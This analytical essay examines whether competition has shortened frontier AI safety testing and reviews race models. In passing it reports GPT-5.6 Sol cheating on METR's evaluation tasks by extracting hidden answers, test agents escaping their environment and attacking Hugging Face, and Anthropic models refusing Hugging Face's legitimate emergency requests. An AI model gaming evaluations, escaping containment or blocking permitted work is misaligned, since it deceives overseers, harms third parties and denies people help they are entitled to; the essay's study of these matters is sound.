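Before releasing a model, developers test it for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour, and outsiders usually learn the results from the system card. OpenAI tested GPT-4 for six months before releasing it in March 2023. Two years later it reportedly gave testers only days with o3, a much more capable model. The evidence that testing became shorter is fairly good, but the claim that competition caused this comes mostly from unnamed staff. In 2026 OpenAI delayed its most powerful model over safety, even though it was trying to catch up with Anthropic.

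### What testers do before a release

Most safety work comes late in a model's development. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* explains that most effective testing and safeguards come after pretraining, because filtering the training data can't prevent every kind of harm. By then the model is already impressive, and each further week of testing delays its sale.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers a typical range of subjects. Anthropic tested whether the model could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon, break into computers or speed up AI research. It also looked for signs that the model might act against people's intentions and checked how it handles requests that affect users' wellbeing. The company's November system card, which Mowshowitz (2026) reviews in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, adds sections on malicious influence campaigns and on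 prompt injection, in which hidden text on a web page or in a document gives an agent false instructions.

Some of these tests can finish overnight, because one program sends the model thousands of questions and another scores the answers. Other tests take weeks, however much computing power a company has. To find out how dangerous a model could be if misused, a developer may give it extra training, called fine-tuning, on specialised material such as virology papers. The developer has to assemble the material, train the model and find experts to judge its answers. If the experts find a danger, the developer has to change the model and test it again.

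OpenAI gave early versions of GPT-4 to specialists in chemical, biological and nuclear risks, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *What happened when WMD experts tried to make the GPT-4 AI do bad things* (2023). The *Financial Times* (2023) reported that each outside expert spent 10 to 40 hours testing the model over several months. Spreading the work out let OpenAI retrain the model using what the experts had found, and probably gave the experts time to think of new things to try, though an expert working full-time could have put in the same hours within a week.

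### From six months to a few days

In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside groups just days to test its latest models. The newspaper spoke to eight people familiar with the matter, according to Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). Some testers had less than a week, and one called this "reckless", saying the company should have been growing more cautious (quoted in City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*). According to Windows Central, testers found a danger in GPT-4 only two months into their work.

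That detail matters more than the comparison of dates. Suppose testers have the same small chance each day of finding a particular danger, and need 60 days on average. They would have a 95% chance of finding it within six months, but only an 11% chance within one week. If automation made the search ten times as fast, their chance of finding it within a week would rise to 69%.

OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, who leads its safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. Its claim is plausible for dangers testers already know how to look for. Automation helps less with dangers nobody has thought of, and those may be the ones that take two months to find.

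The *Financial Times* also questioned what OpenAI was testing. The company had promised to fine-tune models to check for misuse, such as help with biological weapons, but had reportedly done so only with older, less capable ones. The Decoder points out that the safety report for o3-mini includes such a result for GPT-4o but none for newer models. OpenAI had also run tests on checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved during development. A former technical employee called this bad practice, but OpenAI said the checkpoints were nearly identical to the models it released.

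Eight sources is a lot for a claim of this kind, but each may have seen only part of the work. A former employee told Obsolete, which covers the AI industry, that "details about safety procedures were very siloed" at OpenAI. When Obsolete asked about the *Financial Times* story, an OpenAI spokesperson referred it to the company's updated safety framework and did not give testing times.

The sources also said that OpenAI wanted to release models faster to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI. Investing.com mentions DeepSeek as well. Testers can reliably report how long they had, but their accounts of why the company's leaders set those deadlines are less reliable unless the leaders told them.

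OpenAI released o3 and a smaller model, o4-mini, on 16 April, five days after the story appeared. According to OpenAI's system card, its Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and decided that neither model reached the "High" level of risk in any of the three categories it tracked. The group applied a framework that OpenAI had just revised, as Goldman and Kahn (2025) report in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*.

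METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers could lose control of their most advanced AI agents, then publicly confirmed part of the story. It had tested both models before their release. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* quotes METR's statement that it did so "in a relatively short time" and only with simple agent software. METR expected more effort to bring out better performance, so its results may have understated what the models could do.

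### GPT-4o's one-week test

OpenAI faced similar complaints before o3. In 2024 its leaders set a May launch date for GPT-4o, and some members of the safety team felt pressured to hurry through a new testing procedure to meet it, according to three people familiar with the matter who spoke to *The Washington Post* (reprinted in the Sun Journal). OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before the testing began.

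OpenAI compressed its safety tests into a single week, according to the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI crunched safety testing in one week to meet new product launch deadline*. A representative of the preparedness team, which assesses catastrophic risks, acknowledged that the timing had been "squeezed" and said the company was "rethinking our whole way of doing it". One of the *Post*'s sources said, "We basically failed at the process." Windows Central reports that OpenAI's Lindsey Held acknowledged the launch had been stressful.

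This is better evidence of hurry than the o3 story, because someone on the team responsible agreed that the schedule was too tight. But it is weak evidence about competition, because a company may set a launch date for reasons other than a rival's upcoming announcement. It may have booked a venue, promised the product to customers or wanted to keep its staff to a deadline. The lawsuit over Adam Raine's death may bring out records that explain the date.

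### How long outside testers have had

METR often describes its access to a model in its reports, which makes them a useful source on testing times. The table combines these reports with the *Financial Times* account of GPT-4's outside experts.

| Model | Date | What the outside testers had |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 10 to 40 hours of work per expert, over several months |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | An earlier version, from one week before release |
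| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Access from four weeks before release |
| Claude Mythos 5 | June 2026 | A quick test on 38 difficult software tasks, and a little information from Anthropic |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | The final version, a version without its usual restrictions, and the model's unedited reasoning |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | Ten working days with visible reasoning, 212 benchmark scores and an interview with a member of staff |
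| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | Ten working days and five tasks |

Testing times have sometimes grown or stayed the same. METR got GPT-4.5 one week before its release and GPT-5 four weeks before its release, which came less than four months after the *Financial Times* story. OpenAI may have been responding to the criticism, or it may have allowed more time because GPT-5 was a more important release. Anthropic was under great competitive pressure in September 2026, shortly before it published its share-sale documents, but it gave METR the same ten working days for two models in a row.

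Outside testers also see more of a model than they used to. For Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic and supplemented it with its own tests. That approach saves time, but METR had to trust Anthropic for much of its evidence.

More testing time does not always produce a clear answer. METR (2026) tried to estimate GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, meaning how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Sol cheated unusually often, for example by extracting hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. Leaving those attempts out gave 71 hours, with a plausible range from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considered none of these figures reliable.

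METR (2026) had a different problem with Claude Mythos 5, which solved some tasks that no earlier public model had managed. Without harder tasks, METR could not establish an upper limit to the model's abilities. It thought that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully automate research projects lasting several weeks, but wrote that a more confident assessment would need more time, more tests and more information from Anthropic. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that such measurements were becoming more difficult. A fixed ten days of testing therefore gives less certainty as models get stronger.

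Testing a model early gives the developer more time to act on the findings, but the model can change before release. METR (2026) tested an early snapshot of Claude Mythos 5.2 and wrote its observations on 23 September, which gave Anthropic 47 days to act on them before METR published them on 9 November. A developer that wants outsiders to test exactly what it will release has to either delay the release or give them very little time.

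These reports are not fully independent. METR takes no payment, but it notes that OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve its reports on Sol and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR says this review didn't change the Sol report's conclusions, but acknowledges that OpenAI could legally have blocked any that relied on private information. For Opus 5.5, METR (2026) wrote the first draft and Anthropic could then edit it, but METR approved the final text.

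Competition has affected what METR can publish more clearly than it has affected METR's deadlines. In the autumn of 2026, METR examined how much AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic, with access to extensive internal information. Anthropic then removed most of the evidence about risk that METR had found most informative. Its stated reason, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), was that it was removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its overall conclusions, but readers can't check the reasoning behind them.

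On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce would examine its models and safeguards from inside the company. Embedded assessors don't need to wait for a finished model, so testing could depend less on the last weeks before a launch.

### Reports that come after the launch

A report published after a model's release can't help anyone decide whether to use the model on its first day. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists METR's reports on individual models with their dates. METR published its report on GPT-4o on 7 August 2024, nearly three months after the launch. Its report on DeepSeek's R1, done without DeepSeek's involvement, appeared on 5 March 2025, 44 days after the release.

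The delay matters more for R1 than for GPT-4o. OpenAI could have changed or withdrawn GPT-4o if METR had found something alarming, but people had already downloaded R1 and could keep using their copies whatever DeepSeek did.

The list has reports on models from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Alibaba, but none on a model from Google, Meta or xAI. This makes it risky to compare companies by the complaints about them. METR can complain about a short test only if a developer lets it run one, so a company that allowed no outside testing could attract less criticism than one that allowed a week of it.

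### Do rivals' launches cluster?

If companies hurry to respond to one another, their launches should cluster, and some do. METR's report on OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max is dated 19 November 2025, within a few days of Google's release of Gemini 3. On 1 September 2026, Anthropic published its system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, and OpenAI announced that its next model, Astra, was coming soon. OpenAI began releasing Astra within a week.

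But launches also coincide by chance. Suppose two companies each make 12 launches a year on random days. That gives 144 ways to pair a launch by one with a launch by the other. Two launches are close together if the second comes on the same day as the first or up to three days before or after it, which is a span of seven days. The expected number of close pairs is

12 × 12 × 7 / 365 ≈ 2.8 a year

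Five companies form ten pairs of rivals, so they would produce about 28 close launches a year even if they ignored each other. Anyone collecting examples of close launches will therefore find many.

Companies avoid launching at weekends. This doesn't change the result, because any seven days in a row include each weekday once, but it does make same-day launches more common. If two companies launch only from Monday to Friday, the expected number of same-day launches rises from about 0.4 to 0.55 a year.

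If two companies each have 12 launches in a year, chance alone would produce seven or more close pairs only about 2% of the time. The result depends heavily on what counts as a launch. If small updates also count and each company has 24 launches, chance alone would produce about 11 close pairs. For a fair test, researchers would have to settle the list of launches before looking at the dates.

Even when releases really do cluster, the cause can be something other than competition. Developers may all avoid the end of December or prepare products for the same season. In late August 2026, 凤凰网 noted that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had released a new frontier model for almost two months, while safety problems were attracting attention. Both then released one in early September. They may have been racing, or they may have held back for similar reasons and been ready at about the same time.

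Clustered release dates are also weak evidence that testing was shortened. OpenAI reportedly brought o3-mini forward because of DeepSeek's R1, but the model was already essentially finished, and a company can launch a finished product early without dropping any tests. To show that a rival's launch shortened testing, a researcher would need the original schedule.

### Releases held back in 2026

Companies released several models in 2026 more slowly than they could have. R&D World reports that on 26 June OpenAI offered GPT-5.6 Sol only to "trusted partners". OpenAI published the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) for the wider launch 13 days later.

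Anthropic offers its strongest model as two products, Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1. Fable has stricter safeguards in areas such as biology and hacking and is available to everyone, while only people and organisations that Anthropic has vetted can use Mythos directly. When Anthropic first released a safer version of Mythos in June, Dianne Penn, a head of product management there, said the company was being "deliberately more conservative", according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

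OpenAI went further that summer by pausing part of its training and delaying Astra. It did so after AI agents it was testing escaped their test environment in July and attacked the computer systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although Astra had not been involved. The dates in the table come mainly from OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and *Path to Astra* (2026).

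| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| July | Stopped research models from using tools that could reach the internet |
| July and August | Paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks |
| 7 August | Decided that Astra might have critical hacking abilities, and announced a slower release |
| 18 August | Said that its largest planned training run was still on hold |
| 28 August | Restarted that run under stricter security rules |
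| 1 September | Confirmed that Astra had reached the critical level, and promised to release it soon |
| Early September | Began releasing Astra as GPT-6 Astra |

OpenAI's training pause was less complete than some reports suggested. The company continued smaller training runs and restarted the largest one ten days after its August announcement. *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model as It Detects Dark Signs Emerging* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) had described an indefinite halt. Still, Mia Glaese, a safety lead at OpenAI, said in August that the company was "very far from everything running back to normal". OpenAI had also held back training for future versions of Astra, so the pause may have delayed later models too.

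OpenAI's spokesperson would say only that Astra had been "delayed a certain number of weeks" (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model’s advanced cyber features due to hacking concerns*). The attack became public by 22 July and OpenAI began releasing Astra in early September, so the delay was probably about six weeks or less.

OpenAI's delay of its Astra model was the first time the company had paused AI development because of safety concerns, according to Fortune (2026). Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests that it may also be the first public case of any frontier developer slowing a model because of its hacking abilities. OpenAI trailed Anthropic in annualised revenue at the time, and both companies were preparing to sell shares, so the delay is strong evidence that competition does not make delay impossible.

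However, OpenAI had little choice. It had committed in its framework to pausing development of a model that reached the critical level. It had also just had to explain an attack on another company, and releasing a model that was better at hacking a week later would have looked terrible. The delay is better evidence of how a developer behaves after an accident than of how carefully it tests a model when nothing has gone wrong.

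The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team that July. The team had complained about the hurried test of GPT-4o. OpenAI says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Just after OpenAI released Astra, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no developer had made enough progress on safety to keep expanding its models at full speed for much longer (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*).

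### What the delays cost

OpenAI wrote that its new security rules had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no amount. It did say that the extra monitoring of its models now uses about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. That is a serious burden for a company that had closed Sora partly because it was short of computing power.

The cost in lost sales is harder to estimate. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $40 billion in August, or $770 million a week, and most of that kept coming in while customers used older models. If Astra was going to raise revenue by 5%, each week of delay cost about $38 million. The loss could be much larger if customers signed long contracts with Anthropic while they waited.

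Restrictions can also drive away the customers a company most wants. Forlini reports that OpenAI regards sales of AI for cyber defense as a critical source of revenue, yet at first the company gave only a small group of testers full use of Astra's hacking abilities. OpenAI also expected the safeguards to interrupt some legitimate work, and Anthropic accepts that Fable 5.1 will block some harmless requests.

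A safeguard sent Hugging Face to a competitor while the company was dealing with the attack by OpenAI's agents. Hugging Face had a good reason to ask Anthropic's models for help, but they refused because the requests looked like hacking, so it turned to a Chinese model that anyone can download. People are likely to remember which product worked in an emergency.

Still, neither company's business visibly suffered. Anthropic's revenue grew by 45% in the third quarter, while it was restricting access to Mythos. ChatGPT grew from 1 billion weekly users in August to 1.2 billion in late September, although most of them probably never noticed that Astra was late. Both companies might have grown faster without the restrictions, but other growth outweighed any loss.

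Holding back a model can be a way to compete. 凤凰网 suggests that OpenAI's pause pressured Anthropic, which has always presented itself as the more careful company, to slow down as it was preparing its share sale. This is speculation about motives, and the attack on Hugging Face is enough to explain the pause. But a company that sells to banks and governments has a commercial reason to look careful, so competition doesn't only push developers to release faster.

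### Has shorter testing caused harm?

It is much easier to show that a safety test was short than to show that a longer one would have prevented a problem. For example, OpenAI's launch checks for the April 2025 ChatGPT update, which made the chatbot too flattering, included no test for sycophancy, so another month of the same checks might not have caught the problem.

The attack on Hugging Face happened while OpenAI was still testing its models, so it is a poor example of a hurried release. According to 凤凰网, OpenAI had a tool that could have given warning by monitoring the models' reasoning, but had not switched it on because the company underestimated what the models could do. OpenAI later concluded that the safeguards it used in its public products would have prevented the attack. More testing before release would not have solved this problem, and more testing in the same insecure environment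 might have made it worse. Competition may have encouraged OpenAI to spend its time on other things, but there is no direct evidence of that.

A short test may also be reasonable for a small update. METR judged GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to be a low-risk, incremental improvement, partly because it had already examined GPT-5. A developer that releases a slightly better model every month doesn't need to repeat six months of testing each time. But many small updates can add up to a large change, so a company could eventually release a very different model without ever having run a long test.

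Developers could make this question easier to answer by publishing the date on which they found each serious problem. If testers found most of a new model's serious problems in the first three days and none in the following week, stopping after ten days would look sensible. If they were still finding new ones on the last day, the company released the model too early, regardless of what its rivals were doing.

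## Why would companies that value safety still cut it?

Even a company that values safety can be better off cutting its tests, because its success depends partly on how much its rival tests. Suppose two companies compete for a prize worth 100, such as the profits from a new kind of chatbot. If both test equally, each has an even chance of winning. If one tests less, it launches sooner and has an 80% chance of winning. But less testing makes an accident more likely, and an accident at either company hurts both, perhaps because customers lose trust in chatbots generally. Each company that cuts its tests therefore imposes an expected loss, *c*, on both.

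The table gives a company's own expected result, with the value when *c* is 20.

| | Rival tests fully | Rival cuts tests |
|---|---|---|
| Company tests fully | 50 | 20 − *c* = 0 |
| Company cuts tests | 80 − *c* = 60 | 50 − 2*c* = 10 |

Cutting tests raises the company's expected winnings by 30 in either column, from 50 to 80 or from 20 to 50, but also subtracts *c* from its payoff. Cutting is therefore the better choice whenever *c* is below 30, whatever the rival does. The rival faces the same choice, so both cut, neither gains an advantage, and each ends up with 10 instead of 50. In this race to the bottom, each company lowers its safety effort because the other does, although both would prefer that neither did.

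Companies can keep cutting their tests even when they expect to lose from the race. If *c* is 28, each company expects to lose 6 when both cut their tests, but would lose 8 if only it restored them.

A company that cares about harm to other people will resist cutting its tests for longer. If it counts that harm as a further loss of 15, it loses 35 by cutting tests when *c* is 20, so it tests fully. But its less careful rival then wins 80% of the time. A company that thinks its rival is careless may cut its own tests to keep the rival from winning.

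The result depends on how much a company gains by testing less. If a company that tested less won only 55% of the time instead of 80%, it would be better off doing so only when *c* was below 5.

Some executives describe their own position similarly. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Asked if he would support a pause that every competitor joined, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind answered, "I think so," and Anthropic's Dario Amodei said, "I would prefer that." Such statements are easy to make while nobody expects every competitor to pause, but they are what people in this game would say.

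### Who pays for the accident?

Liability changes the game by making a company that cuts its tests pay for more of the damage. If it has to cover its rival's loss as well as its own, cutting costs it 2*c*, so the company gains from cutting only when *c* is below 15. With *c* at 20, a company that cuts alone gets 40 instead of 50, so both companies test fully.

Liability matters even more when the harm falls on outsiders. Suppose cutting tests costs neither company anything but does an expected 200 of damage to the public. Without liability, both companies cut tests, each doing that damage to gain 30. The law wouldn't have to make them pay for all of it, because cutting would stop being worthwhile once a company expected to pay more than 15% of the damage.

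Making companies pay for the damage they cause works less well for disasters, because a company can't pay more than it owns. An expected damage of 200 might be a 1% chance of damage worth 20,000. If the company has only 1,000, its expected payment is at most 10, and it still gains by cutting its tests.

### More rivals, and more knowledge about them

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between any number of teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has an ability between 0 and an upper limit, *µ*, with every value equally likely. It chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, and its score is its ability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score builds the AI. If that team's safety level is 0.7, it has a 70% chance of success and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

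Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 minus its "enmity" towards its rivals, *e*. At an enmity of 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. A company can have high enmity without hating its rivals, for example if it expects them to misuse the AI.

In the simplest version, no team knows how able anyone is, including itself. Lowering safety by a small amount raises a team's chance of winning by that amount divided by *µ*, and winning instead of a rival is worth the safety level times *e*. But it also adds risk in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which is one case in *n* if there are *n* teams. The gain and the added risk balance at

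safety level = *µ* / (*e* × *n*)

or at full safety if this comes to more than 1. Going from two teams to four therefore halves the safety level, unless ability matters so much that everyone stays fully safe.

Armstrong and colleagues also derived formulas for teams that know only their own ability and for teams that know everyone's. The table shows the chance of disaster under these formulas when enmity is 1. Giving up all safety adds one point to a team's score, so ability matters much more in the last two rows than in the first two.

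| Highest possible ability (*µ*) | Teams | Nobody knows any team's ability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 10 | 2 | 0% | 1.3% | 9.7% |
| 10 | 5 | 0% | 0.5% | 22% |

More teams usually mean more danger. The third and fourth rows are the exception, where each team knows only its own ability and going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 1.3% to 0.5%. Only weak teams take large risks there, and the best of five teams is less likely to be weak than the best of two. When all the teams know each other's ability, the leader takes risks if the second team is close behind, which happens more often with five teams.

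Lower enmity reduces the risk in every version of the model. With *µ* at 2 and five teams that don't know anyone's ability, halving the enmity cuts the risk from 60% to 20%.

Developers can see from public benchmark scores how close their rivals are, which makes the race more dangerous under this model. But each team in the model chooses its safety level only once and can't respond to what the others do. Real companies can respond, so knowing about a rival's progress may be more useful than it is in the model.

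Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety as they race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of intellectual work at least as well as people. When more firms share the same total resources, they spend more of the total on speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe.

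In the model, once the number of firms passes a certain point, they keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. In an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the researchers work, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it had raced, so it may as well try to win. This resembles the game with *c* at 28, in which both companies lose by racing but neither gains by becoming careful alone. It could also help explain why executives warn about AI while spending billions on it, though they may believe the expected value is positive.

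In the model, giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. When there are few firms, it may also make AGI safer, because each firm can do more safety work. A limit on computing power could therefore make a small industry less safe. Nobody has established whether today's handful of frontier developers counts as few or many in this sense, so the model gives governments a reason to be cautious about such limits but isn't enough to determine which policy they should choose.

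### Two companies near a danger threshold

Fudenberg and Koh returned to the problem in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (September 2026). In their model, two companies can change speed and react to each other, developing AI at any speed from zero to a maximum. A safety threshold, which could stand for the progress of safety research, rises at a fixed, slower rate. While the more advanced company is above the threshold, a disaster can happen at any time and would end both companies' profits for good. A company earns more as its own AI improves and less as its rival's does.

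The companies can race at full speed, or they can "pace" themselves by staying level with the threshold. Suppose that racing raises a company's profits by about 20% a year, that its rival's racing lowers them by about 10%, and that the threshold rises at half the companies' top speed. Each company's profits then grow by 10% a year if both race and by 5% if both pace. Because pacing lowers growth by 5 percentage points a year, both companies gain from it only if racing carries a risk of disaster of more than 5% a year.

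A company that slows down alone gives up more. It loses half of the 20% growth from its own progress, or 10% a year, while its rival's progress continues to reduce its profits. These two costs divide the possible levels of risk into three ranges, if the risk is the same at any distance above the threshold:

| Yearly risk of disaster above the threshold | What the companies can sustain |
|---|---|
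| Below 5% | Racing only |
| 5% to 10% | Either racing or pacing |
| Above 10% | Pacing only |

In the middle range, each company does best by doing what it expects the other to do. A company can lose only a little by being the only careful one. In one of the paper's examples from this range, a company with a slight lead gets only 1.5% less by slowing down until its rival catches up than by racing throughout. It still races, because slowing down wouldn't persuade the rival to stop racing.

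Faster safety research makes pacing easier. If the threshold rose at 80% of the companies' top speed, the two boundaries would fall from 5% and 10% to 2% and 4%, because the companies would give up less growth by pacing. But pacing also has to start early enough. A leader already far above the threshold may prefer to keep racing, because waiting for safety research to catch up would mean a long period of danger and lost growth.

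Secrecy makes pacing harder to sustain in the middle range. Fudenberg and Koh consider companies that see a rival's progress only when the rival releases a product, so a company can build a lead in private. Assume the growth rates above and companies that discount future profits by 12% a year. At a yearly risk of 5.5%, pacing lasts only if companies discover cheating within about a year and a half. At 7%, it can last even if discovery takes about six and a half years.

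Knowledge about rivals can support restraint here, whereas it increased the danger in the model by Armstrong and colleagues. The difference is that these companies can respond to each other. A company has less to gain by abandoning restraint if it knows its rival will soon notice and start racing too.

Even so, better information doesn't always help. In *Racing to Ruin*, companies could stop developing for good, but not slow down or restart, and each was unsure whether its rival would ever stop. Fudenberg and Koh found that when trust was low, both raced until disaster struck. At moderate levels of trust, quicker news of a rival's decision could at first make things worse, because each company lost little by waiting for the other to stop first. Stopping early became stable again only when the news travelled faster still.

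### How much of the hurry comes from the contest?

Companies might develop dangerous technology quickly even if being first earned them nothing, since they also want their profits sooner and don't bear all the harm they cause. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to separate these motives. The model covers the period between an AI that can automate machine learning engineering and one that surpasses human experts in every field. Three companies each choose how much computing power to devote to making their AI more capable. They compete for a prize worth half the industry's total value, and arriving a year earlier multiplies a company's odds of winning it against a rival by 2.5.

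| Case | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Three companies race | 18 months | 75% |
| They race, but each bears all the harm its research adds | About 37 months | 33% |
| Arriving early doesn't help win the prize | 55 months | 12% |
| One rule sets the same pace for all | 69 months | 6% |

The second row is close to what perfect liability would do within the industry. It lowers the risk from 75% to 33%, but the companies still hurry because they want the prize. Removing only the reward for speed lowers the risk to 12%, but each company still ignores most of the harm it does to the others. Each motive strengthens the other, so the contest's share of the added risk depends on which one Gan removes first. The contest accounts for 91% of the difference in risk between racing and a common rule when removed first and 39% when removed second, for an average of 65%.

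The race is faster and riskier when more companies compete. With two companies, the period lasts almost 28 months and the risk is 53%, while with four or five it lasts less than 15 months and the risk is 81%.

A company that slows down alone reduces the risk much less than a common rule would. If one of three companies slows to the pace the rule would set, the other two cut the share of their computing power used for research from 50% to 35%. The risk falls only to 57%, and that drop is about a quarter of what a rule binding everyone would achieve. UChicago Harris gives a more hopeful account of the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, in which rivals slow down once a company credibly commits to doing so. In Gan's model, the rivals' response depends on the size of the prize, and they can even speed up if the prize is small enough.

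Companies also respond to extra safety work by racing faster, which offsets some of its benefit. If every company raises the share of its computing power used for safety from 5% to 25%, the risk falls only from 75% to about 54%. Under a common rule, the same share would reduce the risk to about 4%.

These figures depend heavily on what Gan assumed. The 75% risk comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Surveys of AI researchers give medians of 5% to 10%, but those aren't estimates for a full-speed race. When Gan starts from a risk of 25%, the contest's average share drops from 65% to 44%. Below about 12%, no reward for arriving early is large enough to make companies race at the assumed speed.

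Gan also chose that speed first and then calculated how strong competition had to be to produce it. If companies hurry because their leaders underestimate the danger, this method would still attribute their speed to competition. The model gives good reason to think that competition could explain most of the hurry, but it doesn't measure how much competition does explain.

### People playing the race

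In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave in such a race. They recruited 471 people online, and their main analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 of them. Each participant played a company competing against one other person to develop a technology. In every round, both chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time, after seeing each other's previous choice and progress.

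A Safe choice moved a player forward by one step and an Unsafe choice by one and a half. Unsafe also paid more immediately:

| Player's choice | Payoff if the rival chose Safe | Payoff if the rival chose Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round. The player ahead at the end won 100 units, or each player got 50 if they were tied. But a winner who had chosen Unsafe could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback rose in proportion to the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

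A single Unsafe choice could therefore be very tempting. In a race of nine rounds, the average length, two players who always chose Safe would each get 59 units. Even in the group with the highest maximum risk, someone who chose Unsafe once against a partner who always chose Safe would win the whole prize with only a 10% risk of a setback, and could expect about 99 units. If both players in that group chose Unsafe every time, each could expect only about 7.

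Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but they found no difference. People's general willingness to take risks, which the researchers measured beforehand, didn't predict their choices either.

The rival's previous choice was a better predictor. A player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high after the rival chose Unsafe as after the rival chose Safe. For example, a player who chose Unsafe 50% of the time after a rival's Safe choice would choose it about 70% of the time after an Unsafe one. However, the researchers hadn't planned this analysis in advance. In a different analysis, which allowed for lasting differences between pairs, players who had just chosen Safe were more likely to switch to Unsafe if the rival had just chosen Unsafe, but their odds were only about a third higher,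 and the result narrowly missed statistical significance.

The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title implies. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about 34%. This effect was barely significant, and it was no longer significant when first-round choices were excluded. By contrast, among players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, each step ahead raised the estimated odds of choosing Unsafe again by about 19%.

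The experiment also can't show that competition made people less careful, because it had no comparison group of people developing the same technology without a rival. And the participants risked only their own winnings, whereas a chatbot company can also harm its rivals and the public. The results are consistent with companies copying each other's risks, but they are only modest evidence, especially since a company has lawyers, safety staff and months to decide.

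### When competition makes products safer

The two-company game has the opposite result if buyers can see which company tests less. Suppose enough of them avoid that company that it wins only 40% of the time, despite launching first. It then loses 10 by cutting its tests, even if *c* is zero. A company without rivals wouldn't face this loss, because its customers couldn't switch to a competitor, so competition makes products safer in this version of the game.

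Usually only some buyers can tell which company is less careful. If accidents cost the companies nothing, three quarters of buyers would have to recognise the less careful company before it would no longer benefit from cutting tests. If the accident cost *c* is 20, one quarter would be enough. Informed buyers and accident costs can therefore deter companies from cutting tests together, even when neither would be enough alone.

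Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, explain when markets reward safety. A company has to know how safe its product is, and buyers have to find out, before they buy or from the harm it does later. Buyers must also prefer safer products and be willing to switch or pay more for them. Damage to a company's reputation, lawsuits and the threat of regulation also give it reasons to make its product safe, particularly if it expects to deal with the same customers for years. The three researchers, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, thought AI companies had these same incentives, but that they were weaker than in most industries.

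Their comparison with cars shows one reason why. In 2018 Volkswagen recalled more than 8,000 vehicles because of a possible brake fault. Drivers have good reason to avoid a car with bad brakes, so a carmaker that sells one can expect to lose customers. But the same fault can kill a pedestrian, who had no say in which car the driver bought. The market gives the carmaker a reason to protect its customers, and pedestrians benefit only because the same brakes protect both.

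Making some AI products safe for the buyer does not protect anyone else. A police force that buys facial recognition software may be satisfied with it while using it to suppress protest. Askell and colleagues note that Microsoft asked for regulation of this technology. A company that paid for safeguards on its own might never earn the money back.

Customers can't judge the safety of aviation software for themselves. AI models are also hard for buyers to inspect, and even developers struggle to explain why a model made a particular decision.

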